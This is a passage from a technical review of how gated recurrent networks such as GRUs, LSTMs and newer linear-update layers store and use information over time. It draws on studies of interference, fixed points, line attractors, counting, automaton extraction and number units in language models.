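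Let $a_s = w_y \cdot w_s$ be the effect on the output of an input that is $s$ steps old, where $w_y$ holds the output weights. The ideal is $a_k = 1$ and zero for all other ages. Sharma and colleagues show that the expected squared error at one step, after the first $k$ steps, is

$$p\nu\,(a_k - 1)^2 + p\nu\sum_{s \ne k} a_s^2 + p^2\mu^2\sum_{s \ne s'} a_s a_{s'} - 2p^2\mu^2\sum_{s \ne k} a_s$$

Here $p$ is the probability that an input is non-zero, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the mean and the mean square of the non-zero values. The four terms have the following roles:

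- The task term is zero when the due input reaches the output at full strength.
- Projection interference is the error from inputs of other ages that leak into the output.
- Composition interference arises when several inputs are present together and their effects add up.
- The mean correction lets leaked inputs stand in for a constant offset, which the output layer lacks.

How often inputs occur determines which terms matter. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\mu$ is 1/2 and $\nu$ is 1/3. If there is an input at every step ($p = 1$), the factors $p\nu$ and $p^2\mu^2$ are 0.33 and 0.25. If only one step in ten has an input ($p = 0.1$), they are 0.033 and 0.0025, so the last two terms almost disappear.

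In the fully linear network, training arranges the directions in a spiral, with each step turning and shrinking an input until it fades. Momeni and colleagues found similar turning and shrinking in their LSTM. But the newest input is the largest in the spiral, whereas the first item is the largest in the LSTM and the small GRUs.

An output unit that sets negative values to zero changes the best arrangement. An input with a negative effect on the output now causes no error by itself, so the network can store inputs that aren't due yet in directions that have this effect. This works only if inputs are rare, because a waiting input can cancel part of the one due now. If the input due now contributes 1 and a waiting input contributes −0.8, the output is 0.2 instead of 1. Sharma and colleagues found that the directions for ages 0 to $k$ spanned about 90 degrees when inputs were frequent, and that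 this changed sharply to about 270 degrees as inputs became rarer.

Networks that also set negative values to zero inside the recurrence made fuller use of this free space by packing all the waiting inputs into it. They could erase an old input in a single step, which a linear recurrence can't do.

When a network can't hold every feature for the whole delay, it drops some entirely instead of storing all of them briefly. In one experiment, a two-unit network received five features of unequal importance. With no delay, it represented all five. With a delay of one step, it kept the three most important, and as the delay grew longer, it eventually kept only one. Remembering a feature for part of the delay brings no benefit, because the network uses it only at the end.

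The repeat task doesn't fit neatly into either regime. Each symbol is rare at any one position, but every step contains a symbol, so nine tokens are always present after nine steps. Composition interference should therefore be strong, and negative directions offer less free space.

### Width that a network leaves unused

A wide state doesn't guarantee many usable directions. Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, put the derivatives of the final state with respect to every earlier input side by side in one matrix. Its rank, the number of independent directions in which inputs can move the state, can't exceed the number of units. They measure how evenly the network uses these directions with the stable rank,

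$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. In untrained ungated networks with 200 units, the stable rank levelled off far below 200 within 100 steps. This also happened with orthogonal recurrent weights, which keep the sizes of the derivatives under control.

They then built a network that shifts its contents down by one block at every step and writes the new input into the top block. It gives each time step separate units, so its state has to grow with the length of the sequence. It learned to copy ten tokens after delays of 100 and 250 steps, while plain and orthogonal networks of equal width did not. At the longer delay, it used 2,160 units to copy ten tokens drawn from a set of eight.

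However, a network with a low stable rank can still retain its earlier inputs. Nine tokens stored in perpendicular directions, each token 0.4 times the size of the previous one, have a stable rank of only 1.19, but an exact decoder could still separate all nine. Dobson and Ragni did not test gated networks and leave the effect of gates to future work.

### Learning when to write

Whether older inputs are worth storing depends on the data. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) compares the demand for older inputs, which falls by a factor $\lambda$ with each step into the past, with the correlation $\rho$ between neighbouring inputs. Ungated linear networks learned to accumulate past inputs only when $\lambda$ was larger than $\rho$, and responded to changes in the input when $\lambda$ was smaller.

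Ordinary regression on the last two inputs has the same boundary. If the target's covariance with the older input is $\lambda$ times its covariance with the newer one, the best weight on the older input is proportional to $\lambda - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two inputs. When $\rho$ is high, the newer input already provides most of the information the older one could add. In the repeat task the tokens are independent, so no token provides information about another.

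Even when memory would help, a gated network has to learn which inputs to keep. With 1 for overwrite, the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to an update gate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} \odot (u_t - h_{t-1})$$

The factor $\partial L / \partial h_t$ must be backpropagated from the end of the sequence through every later step. Gates can preserve this gradient, but only after training has set them correctly, and that training depends on the same gradient. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) tested whether short examples can overcome this problem in *The RNN Homunculus*.

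Each sequence contained two informative tokens, each 0 or 1, among filler symbols, and the network had to report whether the two differed. In the hard version, the informative tokens were at opposite ends of a 100-step sequence. A GRU with ten units, trained only on hard sequences, reached about 70% accuracy on its training data but stayed near chance (50%) on new sequences. In a second run, 40% of the training sequences had both informative tokens within the last ten steps. Accuracy on new hard sequences stayed near 50% for more than 50 passes through the data, then quickly rose to 100%.

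In the successful run, the average update gate value moved towards 0 for filler symbols and rose for informative tokens, so the GRU learned to hold its state or write to it depending on the token. In the failed run, which used only hard sequences, the gate values for the two kinds of token did not clearly separate. The largest gradients recorded at early positions were about $10^{-12}$ in the failed run and between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ in the successful one.

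These gate measurements come from one run of each kind, but Fan and colleagues repeated the accuracy comparison 25 times per setting in a version with two pairs of informative tokens. When 20% of the examples were short, GRUs and LSTMs averaged about 90% or more on hard sequences of every length. Without short examples, both fell to about 50% on long sequences, which is the score a network would get by recognising the pair and guessing the rest. Plain networks stayed near 50% on long sequences with or without short examples.

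When only one pair had short examples, accuracy on the other pair still rose to about 70–85%. Both pairs used the same filler symbols, so learning to ignore filler would help with both, while learning to write a particular token would not. The short examples also needed some filler. Performance was worst when the window for the informative tokens was very small or very large. A very small window leaves little filler to ignore, and a very large one makes the examples hard again.

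The starting biases of these GRUs and LSTMs may explain part of the difficulty. They were within 0.32 of zero, so the gates started near 0.5, a value at which almost nothing stored survives 99 steps. Chrono initialisation would have started the networks much closer to keeping their contents. Two newer designs, Mamba and xLSTM, averaged above 80% on a two-label version even without short examples, and Fan and colleagues could not explain why. Neither started with gates near 0.5. Mamba's step size, which controls how fast its state changes, began between 0.001 and 0.1, and xLSTM's biases followed a power-law schedule. A comparison with equal starting time scales would show how much the short examples contribute.

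### How far back gradients can teach

A gradient from a distant input can also be too weak to stand out from the noise of training. Livi (2026), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculates how many training sequences it takes to detect a dependency over a lag of $\ell$ steps. The answer depends on an envelope $f(\ell)$, which adds up, over all units, how strongly an error signal from $\ell$ steps later affects the weights. Its main ingredient is the product of the fractions kept by the gates, scaled by the optimiser's step sizes. The required number of sequences grows as

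$$N(\ell) \propto f(\ell)^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how often extreme values occur in the noise. For ordinary Gaussian noise, $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are both 2. With more frequent extremes, such as $\alpha = 1.5$, $\kappa$ rises to 3.

The learnability window is the longest lag that a network can learn from a given number of sequences. The window grows only logarithmically with the number of sequences if the envelope shrinks exponentially with the lag, but grows as a power of that number if the envelope shrinks as a power of the lag.

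Livi trained networks with 256 units on sequences of 1,536 steps, in which the target combined inputs from 64 to 768 steps earlier. The last column below applies the formula to the fitted envelopes, with Gaussian noise and everything else held constant:

| Network | Best-fitting envelope | Extra data to extend the window from 100 to 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gate | exponential, rate 0.050 | about 22,000 times |
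| One learned gate shared by all units | exponential, rate 0.071 | about 1.5 million times |
| Separate learned gate for each unit | power law, exponent 1.51 | about 8 times |
| GRU | power law, exponent 0.95 | about 4 times |
| LSTM | exponential, rate 0.004 | about 2 times |

Networks whose units can have different time scales can learn dependencies across many more steps. Each unit's influence may fade exponentially, but a sum of fast and slow exponentials can follow a power law over a long range. The LSTM needs the least extra data at shorter spans because its exponential decays so slowly. But going from 400 to 800 steps would require about 25 times as much data for the LSTM, and still only about 4 times as much for the GRU.

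The GRU's update gates started near 0.05 and the LSTM's forget gates near 0.5, so the comparison between them doesn't isolate the effect of design. Livi also measured the envelopes after training, so they don't describe the early stage when Fan and colleagues' GRUs got stuck. A network must detect a dependency to learn it, but detecting it doesn't guarantee that the network will learn it.

The reach of gradients probably doesn't explain why small GRUs use a magnitude code in the repeat task. The network outputs each token $L + 1$ steps after reading it, where $L$ is the sequence length, so the lag is at most ten steps. Even the fastest-fading envelope in the table would lose only about half its strength over ten steps.

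## Running totals, counts and discrete states

The repeat task requires a network to store every token it has read, but many tasks require only a summary, such as the number of open brackets or whether a review is mostly favourable. A summary takes less room than the items, but the network has to update it as it reads and keep it stable between updates. Probes can find such a value, as they found the running total in the arithmetic GRUs of Hupkes and colleagues, but they don't show what keeps the value stable. Researchers investigate that by studying how the hidden state changes from step to step.

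### Fixed-point analysis

A fixed point is a state that the network's update leaves unchanged. If $F(h, x)$ stands for the whole update, including the gates, a fixed point for zero input satisfies $h^* = F(h^*, 0)$. The analysis goes as follows:

1. Start from a state that the trained network reached on real data.
2. Measure how far one update with zero input would move it, using $q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$, where $N$ is the number of units.
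3. Keep the network's weights frozen and adjust $h$ by gradient descent until $q$ is almost zero.
4. Repeat from many other starting states, because each run finds only one point.
5. Near each point, replace the update with its linear approximation, $\Delta h_t \approx J^{\text{rec}} \Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} x_t$. Here $\Delta h_t$ is the distance from the fixed point, $J^{\text{rec}}$ is the Jacobian introduced earlier, and $J^{\text{inp}}$ is its counterpart for the input.
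6. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $J^{\text{rec}}$ and convert each into a time constant, $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$. If $|\lambda|$ is below 1, 37% of a disturbance remains after $\tau$ steps.

In practice, $q$ only has to fall below a threshold. At $10^{-8}$, a typical unit moves by about 0.0001 per step, or at most 0.02 over a text of 175 words. The method therefore finds slow points as well as true fixed points.

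The choice of input matters in gated networks because the gates respond to it. If zero input shut all the update gates of a GRU, every state would be a fixed point and every eigenvalue would be close to 1. If the analysis instead finds only a few slow modes, most units can't be acting as latches.

### Adding up evidence along a line

Suppose a network with one unit judges reviews using $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$, where $x_t$ is 1 for a positive word, −1 for a negative word and 0 for a neutral one. If $\lambda = 1$, every value of $h$ is a fixed point, so the unit keeps its total through any number of neutral words. Here is the result for a review with three positive words, then 50 neutral words, then two negative ones:

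| $\lambda$ | Time constant in words | Final state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 1.00 | positive |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 0.85 | positive |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | −1.75 | negative |

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the unit has almost forgotten the positive words by the end.

In a network with many units, the total can lie along a line of fixed points. If the state returns to this line whenever something pushes it off sideways, the line is called a line attractor. Take two units with

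$$J^{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. Any state on the axis of unit 1 stays where it is, so that axis is the line attractor. An input that moves the state by (0, 1) has no component along the line at first, but over the following steps it becomes (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), and converges to (1, 0). An input of (1, −1) starts with a component of 1 along the line but decays to zero.

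An input's immediate effect is therefore a poor guide to how much of it the network retains. The retained amount is the dot product of that effect with the left eigenvector, here $\ell = (1, 1)$, which gives 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. The network stores this amount along the right eigenvector, $r = (1, 0)$.

### Line attractors in sentiment classifiers

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied this analysis to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain networks and update-gate networks (GRUs without a reset gate). The data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

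Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp. Training concentrated about 90% of the variance of its state in two or three principal components, where before it had been spread over many more dimensions. When the researchers switched off the input, the state nearly stopped moving within a few steps. They found about 500 fixed points along a roughly one-dimensional curve aligned with the output weights.

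The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two each had one of about 100. Over an average Yelp review of 175 words, the slowest mode keeps about 84% of its content and the next two keep about 17%. Most other modes fade much faster.

Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along the slowest mode, and neutral words barely moved it. The mode's right eigenvector lined up with the curve of fixed points. The LSTM therefore adds up evidence by moving its state along the curve, as in the two-unit example. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found nearly the same arrangement in every combination of network and dataset, though the plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

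The linear approximation is less successful at reproducing the LSTM's behaviour. Its typical error for a single step was about 10% of the length of the next state. This may not be a demanding test, because a single word may change the state only slightly. If a typical word moved the state by a tenth of its length, predicting no change would be just as accurate. The study doesn't report that comparison. The errors built up over whole reviews, and the linearised LSTM classified much less accurately than the original.

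A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. Linear dynamics are therefore nearly sufficient for the task, even though combining local approximations of this LSTM does not reproduce its behaviour.

The line attractor explains how a network can count positive and negative words, but not how it uses their order. The test accuracies indicate how much this leaves out. A bag-of-words classifier adds up a score for each word and ignores the order:

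| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.4% | 88.5% | 79.7% |
| Plain network | 93.0% | 87.1% | 78.1% |
| Update-gate network | 95.7% | 88.0% | 77.7% |
| GRU | 95.8% | 86.9% | 80.3% |
| LSTM | 95.1% | 86.9% | 80.1% |

On IMDB, the bag-of-words classifier beat all the recurrent networks, so their accuracy is no evidence that they do more than count words. On Yelp, the gated networks beat the classifier by about two percentage points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that this is because the networks better handle phrases such as "not bad", in which one word reverses the meaning of another. In a 2020 follow-up, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that modifiers such as "not" move the state into an additional subspace, which changes how the network processes the words that follow.

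### More than two classes

With more classes, the line becomes a surface or a solid. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues studied this in LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate networks in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (2020). They used both real texts and artificial ones. The artificial texts had a vocabulary of one neutral word and one evidence word per class, and each text belonged to the class whose evidence word appeared most often.

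A network needs only two numbers to track the evidence for three classes, because the output layer converts the class scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 14, 12 and 11. Subtracting the average from either set gives 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33, and all triples centred this way lie in a plane. Evidence for the three classes then pushes the state in three directions 120 degrees apart, towards the corners of an equilateral triangle.

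In GRUs classifying artificial texts into three classes, Aitken and colleagues found that two dimensions held more than 97% of the variance of the hidden states. The states filled a triangle with its corners in the directions of the output weights, and the slow points also formed a triangle. For four classes the shape was a tetrahedron, and in general it was a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in more dimensions. In tests with up to ten classes, $N - 1$ dimensions always held more than 95% of the variance for $N$ classes.

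Networks trained on news articles and encyclopedia entries showed less regular versions of the same shapes. The number of slow modes also matched, with two for three classes and three for four classes. The other modes faded within a few words.

Other kinds of labels produced different shapes:

| Labels | Shape of the slow points | Numbers the network tracks |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ exclusive classes | simplex | $N - 1$ |
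| Star ratings (three or five levels) | flat region | 2 |
| $N$ independent yes-or-no labels | square, cube and so on | $N$ |

The networks used two numbers to represent star ratings, although a scale from bad to good seems to require only one. In the GRU trained on five-star Yelp reviews, two dimensions held more than 98% of the variance. They corresponded roughly to sentiment and intensity, so one "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor". An artificial dataset reproduced this geometry when it included both sentiment and intensity scores, but not when it included only sentiment.

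Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from a table of how often each word appears in each class, without using a network. This supports their explanation that the geometry comes from the data. Training also affects the geometry, though, since a strong penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions. The expected square for two emotion labels appeared clearly only after the researchers balanced the dataset.

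As with the walks on a grid, the remaining variance may matter too. In these classifiers it might carry the effects of word order.

### What a small GRU can represent

Jordan and colleagues looked for a line attractor, an unbroken line of fixed points, in GRUs with one and two units, using a continuous-time version of the equations. A single unit can have only three arrangements of fixed points: one stable state, two stable states with an unstable one between them, or the borderline case, in which an extra fixed point attracts the state from one side only.

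Two units allow a much wider range of behaviour. Adjusting the weights by hand, the researchers found 36 arrangements with several fixed points. The arrangement with the most had 11, five of them stable. Five is the largest number of stable points they observed, but they haven't proved that two units can't have more. Two units can also produce an oscillation that continues without input.

One study found no continuous line or ring of fixed points, but it did find that two units can form a pseudo-line attractor, a short stretch along which the state moves extremely slowly. A simpler unit with $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1})$ shows the limits of such an approximation. Its only fixed point is zero, but small values fade slowly because $\tanh(h)$ is almost equal to $h$ near zero. After 100 steps, a value of 0.1 has fallen to 0.077 and a value of 0.5 to 0.12. The smaller total is still useful, but the larger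 one is now hard to distinguish from it.

Jordan and colleagues trained two-unit GRUs to predict the next 29 steps of several systems. The GRUs learned an oscillation and an approximate line attractor, but not a ring attractor. GRUs with up to 16 units did better on the ring, which suggests that networks with more units can approximate a continuous set of states more closely.

Networks with similarly high accuracy can learn different kinds of dynamics. In another task, a two-unit GRU read ten numbers. The first three were either all 1 or all −1, the rest were random noise, and the network had to report the value of the first three. With moderate noise, it learned two stable states, one for each answer, which should work for sequences of any length. With stronger noise, its state oscillated, and the answer depended on where in the cycle the sequence ended. The test loss was almost zero in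 both cases, but the second solution should fail on longer sequences.

### Counting with and without a bound

A standard test of counting uses strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network has to add 1 for each a and subtract 1 for each b, and the string should end when the count returns to zero.

An LSTM cell can keep this count directly. If the forget and input gates are at 1 and the candidate is 1 for *a* and −1 for *b*, the cell's value is the number of *a*s minus the number of *b*s. The hidden state barely distinguishes large counts, since $\tanh(5)$ and $\tanh(6)$ are both above 0.9999, but it clearly distinguishes a count of 1 (0.76) from a count of 0, which is all the output layer needs to recognise the end of the string.

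A GRU can't copy this method because its state stays between −1 and 1, and each write erases part of the old value. Take a unit with an update gate of 0.01 and the same candidates, starting from zero:

| Number of a's | State after the a's | Number of b's that return it to about zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 33 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 49 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 62 |

Each a adds less to the unit's state than the one before it, while each b subtracts more when the state is high. 69 b's are enough to bring the unit back to zero, however many a's the string contains.

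A GRU can count, but only up to a limit. If its weights made each step the same size, such as 0.01, one unit could count from 0 to 100. Several units with two stable states each could store the digits of a binary number, and ten such units could represent 1,024 counts. The limit depends on the number of units and the precision of the arithmetic, and training may not find such a scheme.

The LSTM's advantage also depends on its forget gate being almost exactly 1. At 0.999, the cell reaches only 632 after 1,000 a's, and about 490 b's bring it back to zero, which is the same kind of error as the GRU's. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its input is above about 17, and the cell can then count without this error. (It would stop at about 16.8 million, beyond which adding 1 no longer changes a 32-bit number.)

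Jordan and colleagues link the GRU's bounded state to 2018 experiments by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in which LSTMs easily learned unbounded counting and GRUs did not. These experiments don't rule out counting in GRUs, since a bounded count may be enough for the lengths a task requires.

### Number variables in GRUs and LSTMs

Weiss and colleagues inspected activity in networks as the networks counted. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) also intervened on their networks' activity, using distributed alignment search. Each network read between one and 20 demonstration tokens, then a trigger token, and had to produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, followed by an end marker. The researchers left the numbers 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training. They trained five networks of each kind, usually with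 128 units, and all reached at least 99% accuracy.

The search tested two simple programs. One keeps a single count, which goes up during the demonstration and down during the response. The other counts demonstration tokens and response tokens separately and stops when the two numbers match. Both also record the current phase.

Suppose a network has read three demonstration tokens, the trigger and one response token, so the single count is 2. We replace its count with one from a network that has just read five demonstration tokens. If the first program is right, the network should now produce exactly five more response tokens and stop. The table shows how often such swaps produced the right output, using the rotation described earlier:

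| Network and swapped variable | Three demonstration symbols | One demonstration symbol | Same symbol in both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, single count | 94.6% | 90.8% | 37.0% |
| GRU, separate demonstration count | 48.1% | 60.6% | 25.0% |
| LSTM, single count | 99.3% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| LSTM, separate demonstration count | 54.2% | 40.9% | 86.0% |

In the first two versions of the task, the single count clearly fits better. The networks learned it without receiving number labels. The count is spread over many units, though. In a 20-unit LSTM, two units followed the count closely, but swapping both produced the right output only 39.9% of the time.

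Even in the networks that fit best, the count does not behave exactly like a symbol. In the GRUs trained with three demonstration symbols, swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart, whereas a computer program would handle 3 and 17 equally well. Grant and colleagues therefore call these variables graded. They suggest that the networks' greater experience with small numbers may contribute, since counting to 17 means passing through 3. The training data for the swaps also contained more small numbers, so the search may be partly responsible.

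The GRUs that used the same symbol in both phases don't fit either program well. A plot of one shows its state moving along a line during the demonstration, then jumping back to the start of a parallel line and moving in the same direction. Its speed along the second line depends on the number it has to reproduce. The researchers wrote a third program to match this behaviour, but swaps based on it worked only 58.1% of the time.

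They then replaced the rotation with a more flexible linear map, which doesn't require the variables to lie at right angles. In these GRUs, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 99.1% for the single count, but also from 25.0% to 97.4% for the separate demonstration count. The two programs are hard to distinguish this way because the single count is the difference between the two separate counts, which a linear map can calculate. The third program still reached only 89.4%, so the map can't fit everything equally well. The improvement shows that researchers can extract and edit a count in these GRUs, but not that the GRUs compute with it in that form.

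Csordás and colleagues tested the small GRUs on the repeat task only with a rotation, so this more flexible search would be useful there. If the flexible map allowed single-token swaps in those GRUs, the case for a strict magnitude code would be much weaker.

### Extracting finite automata

Some tasks require only a few distinct states instead of a count. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, extracted automata from trained networks by clustering their hidden states:

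1. Run the network on many sequences and record every hidden state.
2. Divide the recorded states into $k$ clusters, so that each lies close to the centre of its cluster, and treat each cluster as one state of the automaton.
3. For each cluster and input symbol, count which cluster comes next and keep only the most frequent one.
4. Mark a cluster as accepting if the network's classifier gives a positive answer at its centre.

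They applied this method to plain networks, GRUs, LSTMs and minimal gated units, which have a single gate. One task was to recognise the string 0110 among all strings of four binary digits. To solve it perfectly, the automata from minimal gated units needed 6 clusters on average, compared with 11.2 for GRUs and 14.6 for LSTMs.

A harder task was to detect three zeros in a row in strings of 5 to 20 digits. An automaton with four states can do this perfectly, by recording whether it has just seen no zeros, one zero or two zeros, or has already found three. The extracted automata needed far more clusters to reach even 70% accuracy, with averages of 13.6 for minimal gated units, 31.8 for LSTMs and at least 159 for GRUs. For three of the five GRUs, even 200 clusters weren't enough. The networks themselves also made mistakes, but these results are still poor evidence that the GRUs represented the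 task as a small set of discrete states.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the automaton gives the same answer as the network. Hou and Zhou measured it on IMDB reviews, using automata with only two clusters:

| Network | Network's accuracy | Automaton's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 65% | 60% | 73% |
| Minimal gated unit | 82% | 70% | 75% |
| GRU | 81% | 66% | 72% |
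| LSTM | 72% | 67% | 75% |

Random guessing would give a fidelity of 50%, so the automata capture part of the networks' behaviour but miss a lot. These figures may also be too high, because the researchers tested the automata on the same 200 reviews they used to build them.

Hou and Zhou argue that the hidden states of gated networks naturally form clusters. However, a clustering algorithm returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even if the points are spread evenly along a line. Suppose a sentiment network's state is a running total, and we divide it into a positive and a negative cluster. A negative word that subtracts 1 takes a total of 0.5 to −0.5, which is in the negative cluster, but takes a total of 3 to 2, which is still in the positive one. An automaton built from these clusters has only one transition for that word from the positive state, so it must be wrong in one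 of the two cases. Discarding the less frequent transition hides the evidence that the network was keeping a total.

Visible clusters can also come from the test data. The 16 strings in the 0110 task have only 30 different prefixes, counting the full strings, and the network always reaches the same state after reading the same prefix. Its states therefore fall on at most 30 points, however it solves the task.

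Small disturbances to the hidden state can show whether a network uses discrete states or a line attractor. If the states are discrete, like the two stable states in Jordan and colleagues' memory task, a slightly displaced state should return to where it was. On a line attractor, a displacement along the line should remain and change the total. A researcher can also swap two hidden states from the same cluster and let the network continue. If the cluster is one state of an automaton, the rest of the output shouldn't change.

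## Hidden states of gated networks in language models and game-playing agents

Most of the networks discussed so far were small and trained on artificial tasks. A network that predicts ordinary text or plays a game has to store many kinds of information at once, and researchers don't know beforehand which kinds. In one LSTM language model, however, researchers traced a single grammatical fact to two units that use saturated gates to hold it.

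### Grammatical number in an LSTM language model

In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", not with the nearer noun "cars". A network that predicts text word by word must therefore remember whether the subject was singular or plural. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for this information in an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. Gulordava and colleagues had trained it on Wikipedia, with no special training on agreement.

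The researchers set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn. They then measured how often the LSTM still gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Two units stood out, both in the second layer. Unit 988 mattered only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones:

| Example | Intact LSTM | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
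|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | small drop | small drop |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | small drop |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | small drop | 48.0% |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | 54.0% | small drop |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | small drop | 63.7% |

A small drop here means less than 10%, or none. On natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

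The gates of both units behave much like the latch described earlier. At the subject, the forget gate clears the cell and the input gate lets in the subject's grammatical number. The input gate closes one word later, and the forget gate stays near 1 until the verb, when the output gate opens. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay in closing the input gate helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

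Another unit, number 1150, seems to control these gates. Its value stays high from the subject to the main verb and then drops, even if another verb comes between them. It has exceptionally strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative connections to their input gates. When active, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. The evidence for this role comes mainly from its activity and weights. Removing it together with the other units that tracked sentence structure lowered accuracy on sentences with a second noun, but removing it alone had a smaller effect than removing either number unit.

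This arrangement can probably track only one subject at a time. In "the boys that the girl near the cars likes greet the guy", the units have to keep the number of "boys" while the network also needs the number of "girl". *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) follows up this work with nested sentences.

The LSTM still handled short sentences after either unit was removed because it also stores number in other units. A linear classifier trained on all the other units could read the subject's number for several words. When a second noun with the opposite number appeared, the classifier became consistently wrong because these units now stored the latest noun's number. The researchers identified ten such units, and removing all ten harmed performance on easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did. Removing one unit at a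 time can't reveal this kind of storage if the remaining units make up for the loss.

The evidence is stronger for the two long-range number units than for the quotation cell in character-level networks, which nobody had tested by intervention. Setting a unit to zero shows that the network depends on it, and the output weights of both number units clearly separate singular from plural verbs. Swapping the units' cell values between a singular and a plural sentence would test more directly whether they determine the verb form.

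### How far back a GRU and an LSTM look to complete a word

Two networks can be equally accurate but depend on context to different degrees. Madsen (2019), in *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, compared a GRU with an LSTM on word completion, in which the network predicts the whole word after each character. The network has only the earlier words to use before the first letter, but the letters are nearly enough near the end of the word.

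Overall accuracy was 52.0% for the GRU and 51.4% for the LSTM. The GRU did better when it had seen few letters of the word, and the LSTM did better when it had seen more. In one example where the word "grammar" appeared twice, both networks needed at least four letters to predict it the first time. The second time, the GRU needed one letter and the LSTM again at least four.

Madsen also used gradients to calculate how strongly each earlier character affected the score of the correct word. When the LSTM had received only the first letter of "schools", its gradients were spread over almost the whole sentence, but its suggestions had little to do with the earlier words. An old input can therefore affect the output without helping the prediction.

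Both networks had two layers of 600 units, which gave the LSTM a third more recurrent parameters, so the GRU's better use of context wasn't due to having more parameters. But Madsen compared only one trained network of each type and warns that the difference probably depends on the training settings and the task.

### Recurrent layers with a linear update

Several recent language models use recurrent layers in place of some or all of the attention layers of a transformer. Two examples are Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. Like a GRU, each has a state of fixed size, but the state is often a matrix. Gated DeltaNet updates it with

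$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

Here the key $k_t$ is a vector of length 1, the value $v_t$ is a vector, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are gates between 0 and 1. The layer calculates all four from its current input. It reads the state by multiplying it by another vector, the query $q_t$, which gives $S_t^\top q_t$.

We can see what the update does by reading the state along the current key:

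$$k_t^\top S_t = \alpha_t(1 - \beta_t)\,k_t^\top S_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t^\top$$

When $\alpha_t = 1$, this is the last line of the GRU equations, with $\beta_t$ as the update gate and $v_t$ as the candidate. A GRU has one gate for each unit, but here the input determines which direction to overwrite. Everything at right angles to the key is only multiplied by $\alpha_t$.

Suppose the values are single numbers and the state is (5, 3), holding 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under the key (0, 1). Writing 9 under the first key with both gates at 1 changes the state to (9, 3). With $\beta_t = 0.5$, the same write gives (7, 3). Writing 9 to the original state under the key (0.6, 0.8), with both gates at 1, gives (7.16, 5.88). Reading with this key returns 9, but both old items have changed because the new key overlaps with both of theirs.

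In Mamba-2, each head (one of several parallel parts of a layer) multiplies its whole state by a single factor and then adds the new write. If the state holds 5 under the first key and 3 under the second, writing 9 under the first key without decay gives (14, 3). Clearing the 5 first would also erase the 3. Gated DeltaNet can erase selectively, but it uses $\beta_t$ for both erasing and writing, as a GRU does with its update gate. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) controls the two separately, as an LSTM does with its forget and input gates.

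In all these layers, the update is linear in the old state, because the gates, keys and values don't depend on it. Given the layer's inputs, the state is exactly the sum of the past writes, each reduced by later steps. In a GRU, the terms of this sum don't cleanly separate the items. Some mixing can still occur in the newer models, since an upper layer gets its input from lower layers that have already read earlier tokens.

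Most of the storage mechanisms in GRUs and LSTMs could work with a linear update:

- To hold a value, the layer keeps $\alpha_t$ near 1 and $\beta_t$ near 0.
- To store positions separately, it uses a different key for each one. The state is then a tensor product representation, with the keys as roles.
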